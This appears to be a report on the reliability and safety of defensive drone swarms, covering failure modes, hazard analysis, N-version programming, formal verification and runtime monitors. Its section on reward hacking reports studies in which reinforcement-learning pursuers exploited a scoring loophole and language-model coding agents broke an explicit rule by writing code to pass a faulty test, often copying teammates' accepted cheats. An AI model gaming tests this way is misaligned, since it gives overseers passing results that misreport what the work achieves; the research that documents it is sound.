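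All six serious cases involved the same problem, a robot whose motors fail while its radio keeps working. Its neighbours still treat it as a member of the swarm and try to stay in contact with it, so it can hold the group in place. A robot that loses all power causes much less trouble because the others steer around it.

Bjerknes and Winfield tested this with ten e-puck robots by making one or two of them fail on the way to the beacon. They ran each condition ten times and measured how long the rest of the swarm took to get clear of the failed robots.

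| Condition | Mean time to get clear |
|---|---|
| Notional case in which the failure does not slow the swarm | 328 seconds |
| One robot completely dead | 387 seconds |
| Two robots completely dead | 453 seconds |
| One robot with only its motors dead | 879 seconds |
| Two robots with only their motors dead | 1,279 seconds, but only 6 of 10 runs reached the beacon |

A robot that failed entirely delayed the swarm by about a minute, while one whose motors failed but whose electronics still worked delayed it by more than nine. When two robots failed in the second way, the swarm broke down completely in four of the ten runs. In the other six, up to three working robots stayed behind with the failed ones.

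These results undermine the simplest way to calculate a swarm's reliability. If each of N robots fails independently with probability p, the chance that at least one survives is 1 − pᴺ. With ten robots that each fail 10% of the time, the chance of losing them all is one in ten billion. But one surviving e-puck cannot find the beacon, so the formula does not give the chance that the swarm completes its task.

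Bjerknes and Winfield used a "k-out-of-N" model, which counts the swarm as working only while at least k of its N robots work. They set k at five for a swarm of ten and assumed that a robot runs for eight hours on average before it fails. That figure came from two years of records on 13 other robots. Their formula gives a 99.5% chance that the swarm is still working after 100 minutes, and about a 92% chance after 200.

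That version still leaves out the anchoring effect, which gets worse as the swarm grows. A larger swarm is wider, so it must travel further to get clear of a failed robot, and it also moves more slowly. Its width grows with the square root of N, the number of robots, and its speed falls by the same factor, so the time to get clear grows in proportion to N, at about 88 seconds per robot. A larger swarm also has more breakdowns per hour. The number of robots that fail while the swarm is getting clear therefore grows roughly with the square of N, while the number of failures it can tolerate grows only in proportion to N.

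For a swarm of 40, the model gives a time of nearly an hour, during which between four and five robots will fail on average. Bjerknes and Winfield assume that the swarm can recover if no more than 10% of its members, here four, fail, so its reliability is only about 50%. Adding robots to this swarm makes failure more likely, but using more reliable robots helps a lot. When the average time before a robot fails rises from 8 hours to 24, the largest swarm with 90% reliability grows from about 20 robots to 70.

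Winfield and Nembrini had found a similar pattern with a cruder formula, (1 − a)ᴺ − bᴺ, where N is the number of robots, a is the chance that a robot becomes an anchor and b is the chance that it fails completely. In this formula, a swarm is reliable if it has no anchors and at least one working robot. With a at 0.1% and b at 10%, the best size is between three and four robots, and a swarm of 100 is only about 90% reliable. They warned against taking the optimum literally, because so few robots could not produce the group behaviour.

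The exact numbers do not apply to aircraft. The trials used ten slow robots on a floor, and the figures for larger swarms are extrapolations. A quadcopter whose motors fail also falls, so it does not anchor the rest of the swarm.

The more likely equivalent in the air is a drone that can still transmit but can no longer do its job. Suppose a drone's camera fogs over while its radio still works. It keeps reporting that it is on station and keeps winning tasks in the swarm's auctions, so the other drones leave its sector to it. If the radio had failed too, the neighbouring drones could have detected the silence and closed the gap. *Anticipating Degradation* (2025), a paper on fault tolerance in robot swarms, adds that many faults develop gradually, so a drone may spend a long time partly failed.

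### A flaw that every drone shares

Suppose that ten drones each fail 1% of the time, for unrelated reasons such as a cracked propeller or a bad battery. All ten will fail together once in 10²⁰ cases. Now suppose that all ten run the same software, and that 0.1% of situations trigger a flaw in it that makes every drone fail at once. The whole swarm then fails at least once in 1,000 cases, which is 10¹⁷ times as often as it would if the drones failed independently.

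The flaw in this example occurs less often than an ordinary breakdown of a single drone, yet it causes almost every total failure. Adding drones doesn't help. With 100 of them, the chance that all fail independently is even smaller, but the flaw would still make them all fail one time in 1,000. Only finding the flaw, avoiding the situations that trigger it, or giving some drones different software would lower that chance.

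A swarm has no leader to lose, but if its members run identical software, that software could be a common-mode failure point, meaning a single cause that could disable every member at once. Winfield and Nembrini argue that a swarm has no such point because it has no central command, though their own robots were identical. Their analysis covered random faults in individual robots. They treated design errors separately, and acknowledged that these are much harder to analyse for a whole swarm than for one robot.

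Learned policies can have the same weakness. In Gavin and Bronz's simulations, all three pursuers ran copies of one trained neural network, each using its own observations, so they shared any blind spot the network had. Agreement among such drones is weaker evidence than it seems, because if the network mistakes a new type of ambulance helicopter for a threat, ten drones running it may all make the same mistake.

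### Policies that score well for the wrong reason

The score used to train a policy is only a stand-in for what the designers want. Researchers call it reward hacking when a policy exploits a loophole in the score instead of doing the task. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives the example of a drone that earns points for covering users on the ground and hovers near them until its battery is dangerously low. It also cites Skalse and colleagues, who formally define a score as hackable if raising it can make the true result worse. Most scores in practical use are hackable to some degree.

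Gavin and Bronz ran into a related problem with their interceptors. The pursuers lost points for leaving the arena, so they kept away from its walls, and the evader quickly learned to fly there. To stop this, the researchers deducted points from the evader alone when it came near a wall, which confined it to about 5% of the arena's volume.

The pursuers then learned to exploit that penalty. They split up, pushed the evader towards the edge of its permitted space, and caught it when it turned back. This teamwork improved their score in the simulation. But the evader turned back only because of the penalty in its own score, which a real intruder would not face.

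The best pursuers caught the most capable evader in 88% of chases. Gavin and Bronz acknowledge that confining the evader is a strong assumption that affects the practical relevance of their results, so the figure is not an estimate of performance outside the simulation. They closed another loophole in advance by giving neither side points when its opponent crashed, which discouraged both from winning by forcing the other into the ground.

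A training score can also mislead because it reflects only the opponents met in training. Gavin and Bronz trained one set of pursuers entirely against an evader that followed fixed rules. Those pursuers caught such evaders in 65% of chases, but they caught the most capable learned evader in only 3.5%, and in 84% of chases a pursuer crashed. *Agile Interception of a Flying Target using Competitive Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a one-against-one experiment, shows the same problem during training. The pursuer adapted too closely to a predictable evader, so its score fell sharply when the evader improved and recovered when the pursuer found another way to catch it.

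Reward hacking can also spread from one member of a group to another. Vaid (2026), in *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking*, studied teams of coding agents built on language models. Each agent received a programming problem in which one test was wrong, so every correct solution failed it. The agents had instructions not to write code that merely produced the answer the test expected, and to report the problem if they could not complete the task as specified.

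All the agents had a rule against cheating, but 7% of those that worked alone cheated. In teams with a shared record of everyone's work, 33% cheated in the first round, when there was nothing yet to copy. Vaid traced the difference to a sentence in the team instructions saying that code would be accepted if it passed the visible tests, rather than to being in a team. When single agents received the same sentence, 30 out of 68 cheated. Describing how the scoring worked was enough to make many agents break the rule.

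Copying then had a much larger effect. Among agents that saw a teammate's cheat marked as accepted, 94% cheated, compared with 4% of those that saw only honest work. Rejecting the cheats only partly prevented copying. An AI reviewer rejected all but one of 172 cheats, yet 59 of the 172 agents that then saw them cheated too. In networks of 256 agents, where each agent saw the work of six neighbours, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the rest.

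The effect varied between models. It appeared in every OpenAI model that Vaid tested, but Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it saw an accepted cheat. The cheating also did not always last. When the agents in the large networks moved on to a second problem, none of them cheated.

Interceptor drones that sense only one another's position and speed have no obvious way to copy a cheat like this. The danger would be more realistic if drones pooled their experience, for example in a shared record of successful interceptions that influenced later decisions. If the software recorded a success whenever an object disappeared from radar, a false engagement would enter the record as an example to follow. Vaid's results also give testers a reason to distrust trials of single drones, because the same model, without retraining, behaved very differently once it could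 see what others had done.

### Does it help that no drone is essential?

Supporters of swarms often argue that swarms are dependable because they can lose any one member and carry on. Winfield and Nembrini broadly agreed in 2005, concluding that swarms deserve to be called robust and that this robustness takes no special effort from the designer. Winfield later challenged the assumption that swarms are robust by default, in a paper with Bjerknes. The two conclusions are compatible if swarms are claimed to be robust only when drones fail completely and independently, and only while enough working drones remain.

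How many are enough depends on the task. If any drone can intercept an intruder alone, losing one leaves the swarm with one fewer interceptor. If several drones have to herd an intruder away from a building, a loss may matter much more because, as *Modeling Large-Scale Adversarial Swarm Engagements using Optimal Control* notes, a destroyed drone no longer exerts pressure on the intruder.

Another argument for swarms comes from Daniel Trusilo, a researcher at the University of St. Gallen, who writes in the Lieber Institute's *Responsible AI Symposium* that individual drones can become less predictable while the swarm becomes more reliable. For example, a swarm might stop more intruders even though nobody can predict which drone will intercept which one. This is plausible, but Trusilo gives no measurements. By reliability he also means only that the swarm achieves its objective, so a swarm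 could become more reliable in that sense and still bring down more friendly aircraft.

Although a swarm doesn't need any particular drone to stop an intruder, extra drones can make false engagements more likely, because a mistake by any one drone is enough to cause one. Suppose a friendly aircraft passes ten drones, each of which is allowed to engage on its own judgement and has an independent 1% chance of mistaking the aircraft for a threat. The chance that at least one drone makes the mistake is 1 − 0.99¹⁰, or about 10%. With 100 drones, it is about 63%.

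Designers could require two of the ten drones to agree before either engages, which would cut the chance of a false engagement to about 0.4%. However, an intruder that only one drone could see would then get through. The improvement also depends on the drones making independent mistakes, and drones that run the same classifier often make the same ones.

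## What can expert programming prevent?

Experts can stop a swarm from doing many of the harmful things they foresee. Before testing, they work out what could go wrong, turn each danger into a requirement that a test can measure, and set limits that no drone may cross. This work does little about dangers nobody foresaw.

Most of the evidence comes from civilian swarm robotics, particularly work at the University of Bristol, and from experiments in which students or AI systems programmed an imaginary missile defence. None of it comes from a defensive swarm in service.

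### From hazards to requirements

Engineers start with a hazard analysis, in which they list the ways a system could cause harm and trace what might lead to each. No test could show whether a swarm meets a hazard such as "Drones might collide", so engineers turn it into a requirement such as "No two drones shall come within 30 metres of each other in flight", which anyone with the flight records can check.

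Some requirements apply to each drone and others to the whole swarm. Ten drones might all obey a speed limit and still crowd together on the north side of a site. Designers therefore also need a requirement such as "at least one drone shall be able to reach any point on the boundary within 15 seconds", which depends on where all the drones are.

Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2023), in *AERoS*, point out that safety standards for robots cover individual machines but not harm that arises from a swarm's emergent behaviour. They adapted AERoS, their process for filling that gap, from guidance on machine learning and intend it for any swarm, including airborne ones. Their example is a cloakroom where robots store and fetch jackets at events for 50 to 10,000 people.

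### One requirement followed through AERoS

One hazard in the cloakroom is that robots could block a path that people need. AERoS covers this hazard in all six of its stages.

1. **Scoping.** The team lists the hazards and describes the room, the robots' sensors and radios, and the job the swarm has to do. The requirement is still general at this point: the swarm must not block critical paths, however it works.
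2. **Safety requirements.** The team adds numbers. Fewer than 10% of the robots may be stationary outside the delivery site at any time, and a robot counts as stationary once it has not moved for more than 10 seconds. Related requirements cover breakdowns. For example, the number of stationary robots may rise by less than 10% when a tenth of the swarm loses all communication. A safety engineer reviewed the requirements.
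3. **Data.** The team decides what information the robots may use and what the tests must measure. A robot can exchange data only with others within 5 metres. The simulations have to include total communication failures, and the testers have to record how many robots stop.
4. **Designing the behaviour.** Designers write rules for individual robots, or let a program evolve them, and check in simulation that the swarm does its job. They log how their choices meet the requirements.
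5. **Verification.** The team checks the behaviour against the safety requirements. For the 10% rule, Abeywickrama and colleagues suggest modelling the swarm as a set of states with probabilities of moving between them, and using a monitor to record when a robot's speed falls to zero and how long it stays there.
6. **Deployment.** The team installs the software on real robots, lists the ways in which reality will probably differ from the tests, and tries the swarm in a controlled storage area where someone can shut it all down.

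At each stage, the team also writes an argument linking the evidence to a safety claim, and returns to an earlier stage when it finds a problem.

The 10% rule shows how hard it is to choose a good threshold. In a swarm of 100, nine robots could park in front of the fire exit without breaking the rule. But one stationary robot is 20% of a swarm of five, so no robot in that swarm may pause for more than 10 seconds outside the delivery site.

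The Bristol group later used the rule with exactly five robots. Abeywickrama, Lee and colleagues (2024), in *Autonomous Robotic Swarms*, ran 1,000 simulated trials of 200 seconds each and recorded every robot's speed and whether it was in the delivery zone. The swarm broke the rule, and the group proposed dispersing the robots better to prevent clusters. They had also required that no robot ever enter a zone in front of the fire exit, which covers the case of the nine parked robots.

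AERoS therefore helps engineers turn a vague worry into a test that a swarm can fail. No one knows whether swarms built this way have fewer accidents. The 2023 paper does not follow a single example through the whole process, and it does not cover robots that learn.

### The safe swarm checklist

Looking for hazards with a checklist takes less work. *A checklist for safe robot swarms* (Hunt and Hauert, 2020) gives ten questions for engineers to answer before they deploy a swarm. Four concern ethics, the law, whether investigators could analyse a failure, and whether users can step in to prevent unwanted behaviour. The other six cover physical harm, unsafe behaviour and security, with one question on each for the individual robot and one for the swarm.

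Hunt and Hauert apply the questions to an imaginary swarm of 100 small floating robots that monitor pollution in a harbour. One robot is too small to damage a boat, but all 100 together might, so the designers would add safeguards against crowding. One robot with a disturbed sensor might flash the wrong colour and worry people on the quay, whereas a fault in the collective behaviour could let pollution go unnoticed.

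Two of the answers conflict, although each makes sense on its own. One lets an operator stop the swarm with a broadcast message, after which all the robots head for one area of the harbour for collection. This causes the crowding that the other answer was meant to avoid. The conflict would be easy to fix, for instance by calling the robots in a few at a time.

The question about stopping the swarm is much harder for aircraft than for floating robots, which can simply switch off. A quadcopter that switches off falls on whatever is below. Designers of a defensive swarm would have to define what "stop" means for a drone on patrol, one returning with a damaged rotor, and one a second away from its target. Hunt and Hauert call their exploration theoretical and the checklist preliminary, so its value so far is in the questions it raises.

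### Who writes the rules, and which limits are fixed

Experts also choose between hand-written rules and learned policies. An engineer can point to the lines of code that carry out a requirement in hand-written rules, but not in a learned policy. A learned policy may perform much better, though, as it did in Gavin and Bronz's simulated chases. Even hand-written rules are less transparent for a swarm than for a single machine. For example, reading the two rules that each wolf follows would not reveal that the wolves form a circle around the moose.

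As a compromise, a learned policy can choose the manoeuvres within limits that people have written. *A Safety-Driven Architectural Framework for Fail-Operational Drone Swarms in Critical Missions* (2026) describes a similar design for search-and-rescue swarms, in which a carefully checked software layer keeps the unverified swarm software from interfering with the flight controls. The design is conceptual, and its safety argument is theoretical.

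A defensive swarm needs at least four hard limits: a bounded area, a minimum separation between drones, a list of objects it must never engage, and a safe response to lost contact.

These limits must allow for the distance a drone needs to stop. A drone that flies at 40 metres a second and can brake at 8 metres per second squared needs 40²/(2 × 8) = 100 metres. If its software takes half a second to react, it travels another 20 metres before it brakes, so it must start reacting 120 metres before the boundary. Two such drones flying straight at each other must start reacting when they are 270 metres apart if they are to stay 30 metres apart. If they were programmed to react only at 30 metres, they could not stop in time to keep that distance.

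Limits can also conflict. A drone at the edge of its area may have to leave it to avoid colliding with another drone. Someone has to decide beforehand which limit takes priority, and the answer may differ along the boundary, because leaving the area briefly may be harmless over a field but dangerous beside an airport.

Lost contact is the hardest of the four because the right response depends on what the other drones are doing. Flying home is sensible for one drone that loses its radio link. But if the ground station fails, all the drones lose contact at once, and under the same rule they would all fly home, leaving the site undefended. They could take turns returning instead, if they can still communicate with one another. AERoS sets a limit on how much worse a swarm may perform when some robots lose communication, but its example requirements do not specify what those robots should do.

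### A rule to protect friendly drones

Suppose designers write this rule: "A drone shall not engage any object that has correctly answered an identification query in the past five seconds." The rule is clear, easy to program and easy to test.

A friendly reconnaissance drone then flies home with a broken transmitter. It cannot answer, so the rule does not protect it, and an interceptor brings it down. The software has followed its rules without error. The British Tornado was in a similar position in 2003, when its identification equipment failed.

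Designers could program the swarm to keep treating an object as friendly once it has identified itself, for as long as the sensors track it without a break. This protects a drone whose transmitter fails in view of the swarm, but not one whose transmitter failed before it could identify itself, or one that goes behind a hill and can't identify itself again when it comes out. The drones also have to share these identifications. If one drone receives an identification and its message to the others is lost, another may still attack.

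Next, they could add a list of expected flights and forbid the swarm from engaging anything that matches one in place and time. That protects the silent drone if it returns on schedule, but not a friendly aircraft whose flight nobody announced, like the border agency's drone that the American military shot down in February 2026.

Finally, the designers could reverse the rule so that the swarm may attack only objects it has positively identified as hostile. Most silent friendly drones would then be safe. But the swarm would have to let through every intruder it could not identify in time, and it would still attack a friendly drone that looked and behaved like an enemy. Each change protects more friendly drones, but the designers would make it only after thinking of a case the previous version missed.

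The cloakroom robots have a similar weakness. They must slow to less than 0.25 metres a second within 3 metres of a guest, but may go faster near trained staff. To locate people, they rely on a requirement that the swarm operate only where everyone has a device that shows their location. Abeywickrama and colleagues (2023) validated every safety requirement in simulation except that one. The robots could fail to locate a guest who left the device in a checked coat, much as with a drone whose transmitter is broken.

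### Sensible robots in a badly behaved swarm

Experts can foresee a hazard and still fail to prevent it if they write a requirement for the swarm but give no robot a rule that achieves it. In the 2024 cloakroom study, each robot wandered at random and steered around obstacles. The swarm entered the forbidden zone by the fire exit, both in simulation and with real robots, because the robots apparently had no way to recognise the zone. The researchers proposed marking the exit with a radio beacon and redesigning the robots to avoid it.

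The same study has a better example of good individual rules that combine badly. In the simpler of its two simulators, the robots were more often avoiding something than searching for, picking up or delivering items. Avoiding a collision is always sensible for the individual robot, but when five robots share a room less than 4 metres across, they can spend most of their time dodging. Abeywickrama and colleagues (2024) warned that this could lead to livelock, in which every robot keeps moving and none makes progress. They planned to add random time limits to the avoidance behaviour.

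A robot in livelock keeps moving, so it would not count as stationary under the 10% rule. The designers had foreseen robots that stop, but they needed a further requirement for robots that move without doing anything useful.

### Do separate teams make different mistakes?

In N-version programming, several teams write the same program separately, so one team might account for something another overlooks. All the versions run at once, and the system uses the majority's answer. A swarm could classify objects this way, or its designers could give different drones different software to guard against a flaw that every drone would otherwise share. If the versions fail independently, the majority will very rarely be wrong.

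*An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (Knight and Leveson, 1986) tested whether independently written versions of a program fail independently. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a simple anti-missile program, which examines radar reflections, decides whether they come from a threat, and signals whether to launch an interceptor. They all worked from the same specification and were told not to discuss it with one another. Each version had to pass 200 random test cases to enter the experiment. Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 on a million more and compared their results with those of a program that had already been through several million tests.

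The versions were very reliable. Six never failed, and 23 gave correct results in more than 99.9% of cases. But at least two versions failed together in 1,255 of the million cases, and in two of those, eight failed at once. If the versions had failed independently, two or more would have failed together in only about 126 cases.

Some of the shared mistakes were subtle. Four programmers compared the cosines of two angles instead of the angles themselves, which is correct in exact arithmetic but can go wrong when a computer rounds the numbers. More than one programmer, when checking whether three points lay on a straight line, remembered that the angle could be zero but forgot that it could be 180 degrees. Knight and Leveson blamed gaps in the programmers' knowledge of geometry and numerical methods, not the specification. The programmer with the most real-time programming experience made several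 of the same mistakes as others.

Algirdas Avizienis, who helped invent N-version programming, and three of his former students objected that the experiment's programming process was too casual, that 200 acceptance tests were too few, and that the problem was too small to allow much diversity. They also cited their own study of six versions, in which the programmers removed 82 faults before acceptance and only one pair was identical. These objections are taken from quotations in Knight and Leveson's *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, which is not a neutral source because it defends their own work.

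Knight and Leveson replied that their versions failed less often than those in any of the critics' studies that had published failure rates. They also argued that two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input, so counting identical faults doesn't show how often programs fail together. The critics' six versions followed a 64-page specification that prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to differ. A NASA-led group that included one of the critics, John Kelly, had since tested 20 versions of another program and also rejected the hypothesis that versions fail independently.

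The reply is convincing on the narrow question of independence. The critics could still be right that a stricter process would reduce shared failures, but they had no controlled comparison to show it. Michael Lyu, another of the critics, later wrote *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* with Cai and Vouk. The paper describes the method's reliability and the correlation of faults as still debatable.

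AI coding agents have made the experiment easy to repeat. In *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (2026), Ron, Baudry and Monperrus gave the original specification to 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the acceptance test.

| | Knight and Leveson, students | Ron and colleagues, AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| Versions tested | 27 | 48 |
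| Versions that never failed | 6 | 27 |
| Cases in which two or more failed | 1,255 | 429 |
| Number expected if failures were independent | about 126 | about 115 |
| Average failures per million, one version | about 700 | 387 |
| Average failures per million, majority of three | about 40 | 131 |

Voting helped in both experiments, but far less than it would have if the versions had failed independently. At the students' failure rates, independent failures would have given three versions an average failure rate of about one in a million, but the actual average was 40 in a million. Knight and Leveson concluded only that the assumption of independence was false for this problem, and that reliability estimates which depend on it may be too optimistic. They did not claim that N-version programming was useless.

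Voting helped the AI-written programs less because one mistake dominated. Many of them calculated the wrong circle when checking whether three points fit inside one. This mistake persisted across agents and programming languages. About two-thirds of the possible groups of three programs never failed. The rest failed about 416 times on average and never more than 419, which suggests that voting removed nearly all the individual mistakes but left the shared one.

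Using different AI models to write the programs helps somewhat. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) compared programs from twelve models on 224 problems. A majority vote among five programs from different models raised reliability from 0.88 to 0.91, which was 44% of the gain expected if the programs had failed independently. When all the programs came from the same model, the vote achieved less than 30% of that gain.

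Testers may overlook the same cases as programmers. Knight and Leveson's reply cites a study by Shimeall and Leveson of eight versions of a program, in which extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that made several versions fail together. A programmer who forgets that three points in a line can form an angle of 180 degrees probably won't test for it either.

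## What can mathematical proof guarantee?

Formal verification uses mathematics to show that a model of a system has a stated property in every situation the model allows. Because it covers all of those situations, it doesn't depend on a programmer or tester thinking of each one. Such a proof can rule out some unintended outcomes within the model, but the model usually has to be small or very simple.

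The evidence comes from models of simple robots, a surveillance algorithm for drones, and outdoor flights by eight research quadcopters, not from any defensive swarm.

### A model, a property and an exhaustive check

Engineers first build a model that lists the states each drone can be in and the steps between them. They then state precisely the property they want to check, and a program called a model checker follows every possible sequence of steps. If a sequence breaks the property, the program reports it as a counterexample.

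Suppose a drone can be in any of five sectors and is either patrolling or chasing, which gives it 10 states. Two such drones have 10 × 10 = 100 joint states, and in 20 of those they are in the same sector. To prove that the drones never share a sector, the checker starts from their initial positions and follows every possible move. If it never reaches any of those 20 states, the property holds for the model.

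Engineers often write properties in temporal logic, which adds symbols for time to ordinary logic. G means "at every moment from now on", and F means "now or at some later moment".

- **A safety property:** no two drones ever come closer than d. In symbols, G (distance(i, j) ≥ d) for every pair of different drones i and j.
- **A progress property:** every intruder eventually has a drone assigned to it. In symbols, G (intruder(k) → F assigned(k)) for every intruder k.

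A test can refute the safety property if two drones come too close together, even for a moment. No test of finite length can refute the progress property, because the swarm might still assign a drone after the test ends. The progress property is also too weak for a defence, since a swarm would satisfy it by assigning a drone an hour after the intruder had hit the site. A useful version needs a deadline, such as F≤5 for "within five seconds". Researchers already plan drone missions from timed requirements like this. *Distributed Continuous Aerial Surveillance by UAS Swarms Under Formal Mission Specifications* (2026) cites work that uses them to avoid collisions and share out tasks.

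### Why the number of states explodes

If each drone has 10 states, n drones have 10ⁿ joint states. Ten drones have 10 billion, which a checker that examines a million states a second could cover in under three hours. Twenty drones have 10²⁰, which would take it more than three million years. A realistic model would need far more than ten states per drone, because it would have to include altitude, speed, battery charge and the messages each drone has received.

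The problem appears in practice with very small swarms. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Robot Swarms* (Kouvaros and Lomuscio, 2015) modelled robots on a grid of 25 squares. Checking one property took 1 second for one robot, 15 seconds for three and 197 seconds for five. With seven robots, the program did not finish within the time limit.

### A published proof that was wrong

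Even small models can reveal mistakes that people and simulations have missed. In 2008, Kingston, Beard and Holt published a method for drones to share surveillance of a border. The drones fly along a line at the same speed and exchange information only when they meet. When two drones meet, they fly together to the point where their stretches of the border should join, then separate. At first, the drones may have the wrong figures for the border's length and the number of drones.

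The original paper measured time in crossings, one crossing being the time a drone needs to fly the whole line. It claimed that every drone would have the correct figures within three crossings and that all would settle into their own stretches within two more. *A Mechanized Proof of Bounded Convergence Time* (Greve, Davis and Humphrey, 2022) reports that the original paper had close to 200 citations and that extensive simulations supported it. In 2019, Davis, Humphrey and Kingston used a model checker to find a case with only three drones in which getting the correct figures took three and a half crossings.

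The checker did confirm the limit of two crossings for the second phase, but only for up to six drones. The check for six took about 20 days on 40 processor cores. Avigad and van Doorn (2020), in *Progress on a perimeter surveillance problem*, then proved by hand that n drones with correct figures always settle within 2 − 1/n crossings. For example, if one crossing takes ten minutes, five drones settle within 18 minutes. They could not find a similar limit for the first phase, but showed that that phase can take nearly four crossings in a large swarm.

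Greve and colleagues checked the hand proof with a theorem prover, a program that verifies each step of a proof. Because the proof covers swarms of every size, the program doesn't have to examine the states of each swarm separately. However, the proof assumes that the drones turn around instantly, that none of them fails, and that the border does not change.

### Results for swarms of any size

One way to reduce the number of states is to count the drones in each state without recording which drone is which. This works if the drones are interchangeable. *Finding Cut-Offs in Leaderless Rendez-Vous Protocols is Easy* (2020) notes that this makes many verification problems solvable for systems of identical members. For drones with 10 states each, the saving is enormous:

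| Drones | Joint states if each drone is tracked | Joint states if drones are only counted |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 100 | 55 |
| 10 | 10 billion | 92,378 |
| 100 | 10¹⁰⁰ | about 4.3 trillion |

Counting alone doesn't cover a swarm whose size isn't known in advance. Kouvaros and Lomuscio looked for a cutoff, a number of robots beyond which adding more cannot change the result of the check. Once they find it, they need to check only swarms up to that size.

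They applied this to the alpha algorithm, which Winfield and Nembrini had used in their study of half-failed robots. A robot following it turns around when it has too few neighbours in radio range. They checked whether every robot would keep regaining contact with enough others, however long the swarm ran. This property failed at the cutoff of three robots, so it fails for every larger swarm too. In the counterexample, two robots head east while the third heads west and then turns around. All three then move east at the same speed, so the third never catches up.

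A real robot would probably drift out of step eventually, so this failure may matter less in practice than in the model. The method also cannot deal with collision avoidance, the safety property in the earlier example, because it allows any number of robots in a finite space. On a grid of 25 squares, for example, 26 robots cannot each have a square to themselves.

Some useful properties hold only when a swarm is large enough. In *Verifying Emergent Properties of Swarms*, Kouvaros and Lomuscio developed a procedure to find a threshold swarm size above which a property either always holds or always fails. They applied it to the beta algorithm, another method for keeping robots together, and asked whether all the robots would eventually form one permanent group. The threshold was 16 robots, and they concluded that the property fails at that size and therefore in every larger swarm.

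That procedure is guaranteed to reach an answer only under strong assumptions: the robots are identical, they move in step on a finite grid, and a robot that leaves one edge reappears at the opposite edge. The procedure can handle a few types of robot, but a swarm in which every drone has developed its own faults would be much harder to model.

No general method can avoid such restrictions. Apt and Kozen proved in 1986 that checking a property for every possible number of members is undecidable, so no program can give the right answer in every case. Kouvaros and Lomuscio's search for a cutoff may therefore run forever, and *Automatic Verification of Parameterised Interleaved Multi-Agent Systems* (2013) states that a cutoff may not exist.

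A small change in assumptions can make a solvable problem unsolvable. In *Parameterized Verification of Algorithms for Oblivious Robots on a Ring*, Sangnier, Sznajder and colleagues (2017) showed that safety for robots on a ring of any size is decidable if the robots move in step, but undecidable in general if each moves at its own pace, as real drones do.

It is harder still to prove that a swarm can stop an intruder whatever the intruder does. This is a question about strategy, and neither side sees everything the other is doing. According to *Formal Verification of Probabilistic Multi-Agent Systems for Ballistic Rocket Flight* (2025), checking such properties ranges from very slow to undecidable if the participants remember everything they have observed.

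Engineers can still prove things about a particular swarm despite undecidability. Avigad and van Doorn proved their result for any number of drones by using the structure of one algorithm. Engineers can also divide the work. *Verifying Behaviour of Swarms of Autonomous Cyber Physical Systems* describes projects that did this for simple robots and small groups of autonomous sea vessels. The engineers first verified each vehicle's design against its specification, then checked the swarm using only the specifications, which leave out most of each vehicle's internal detail.

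### Proving that something is likely

A defensive swarm will sometimes lose messages or misread a sensor, so few useful properties hold with certainty. Probabilistic model checking calculates how likely a property is to hold. For example, P≥0.95 [F≤10 assigned] means that there is at least a 95% probability that the swarm assigns a drone within ten time steps.

Lomuscio and Pirovano combined this with size thresholds in *Verifying Emergence of Bounded Time Properties in Probabilistic Swarm Systems*. Their simulated robots all start in one corner of a grid and keep moving to the neighbouring square with the fewest recorded visits, choosing at random to break ties. On a grid of nine squares, 38 robots are enough for a 95% chance of visiting every square within two moves, and 51 are enough for 99%. On 25 squares, with four moves allowed, 145 and 183 robots are enough. Smaller swarms might also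 be enough, since the method doesn't look for the minimum. On a grid of 100 squares, the program ran out of time before it found a threshold.

Some events have no known probability, such as the order in which robots act. *A Counter Abstraction Technique for the Verification of Probabilistic Swarm Systems* (Lomuscio and Pirovano, 2019) handles these by assuming the worst possible choice. The same assumption could be used for an intruder whose route nobody can predict, but verifying swarms of every size is again undecidable.

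The accuracy of the calculated probability depends on the accuracy of the probabilities engineers put into the model. If they assume that the radio loses 1% of messages and it loses 40%, they learn little about the real swarm from the result. They can also estimate a probability from random runs of a larger model, but then the check is no longer exhaustive.

### Runtime monitors and a simpler controller

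A runtime monitor avoids much of the state explosion because it checks only the swarm's current situation and what could happen next. If a drone is about to break a limit, the monitor switches control from the main software to a simpler controller that engineers have verified. As long as the monitor and the simpler controller work, engineers don't have to prove that a learned policy is safe.

The white paper *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance* comes from TII, an Abu Dhabi research institute that is developing such systems. The paper traces runtime assurance to Sha's 2001 work on using simplicity to control complexity. The aerospace industry already uses runtime assurance for individual aircraft and spacecraft.

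The monitor has to act while the simpler controller can still succeed, which for the drone in the earlier example means at least 120 metres before the boundary. But if it acts too early, it will interrupt manoeuvres that would have been safe.

The simpler controller's response must also be safe for the whole swarm. TII describes a light show in Melbourne in July 2023 where as many as 440 of 500 drones attempted emergency landings in a river after a technical fault, and almost 350 were lost. Like the rule of flying home when contact is lost, an emergency landing may be sensible for one drone but harmful when hundreds attempt it at once.

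*Vision-and-Language Navigation for UAVs* (2026) describes methods for proving that a single drone will keep a safe distance from obstacles, but says they are insufficient for swarms, where failures can spread from one drone to another.

### Checking for collisions in flight

In *Robust Safety Assurance for Robotic Swarms Using Decentralized Collision Verification*, Phillips, Tran and Bradley (2026) tested a runtime monitor on eight identical quadcopters outdoors. Few swarm studies include outdoor flights, and this one reports in detail how well a mathematical guarantee held on cheap hardware.

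Every half second, each drone runs the same procedure:

1. It estimates its position and velocity and adds a margin for error, which for position is 1.5 metres.
2. It calculates a box that should contain everywhere it could be during the next four seconds. The software pushes each face of the box outwards as far as the drone's movement could carry it. It then repeats the calculation with shorter time steps, which usually gives a smaller box, until it has used about five thousandths of a second.
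3. It broadcasts the box to the other drones.
4. It compares its own box with each box it receives. If two boxes overlap, the drone brakes and hovers until the ground station gives the all-clear.

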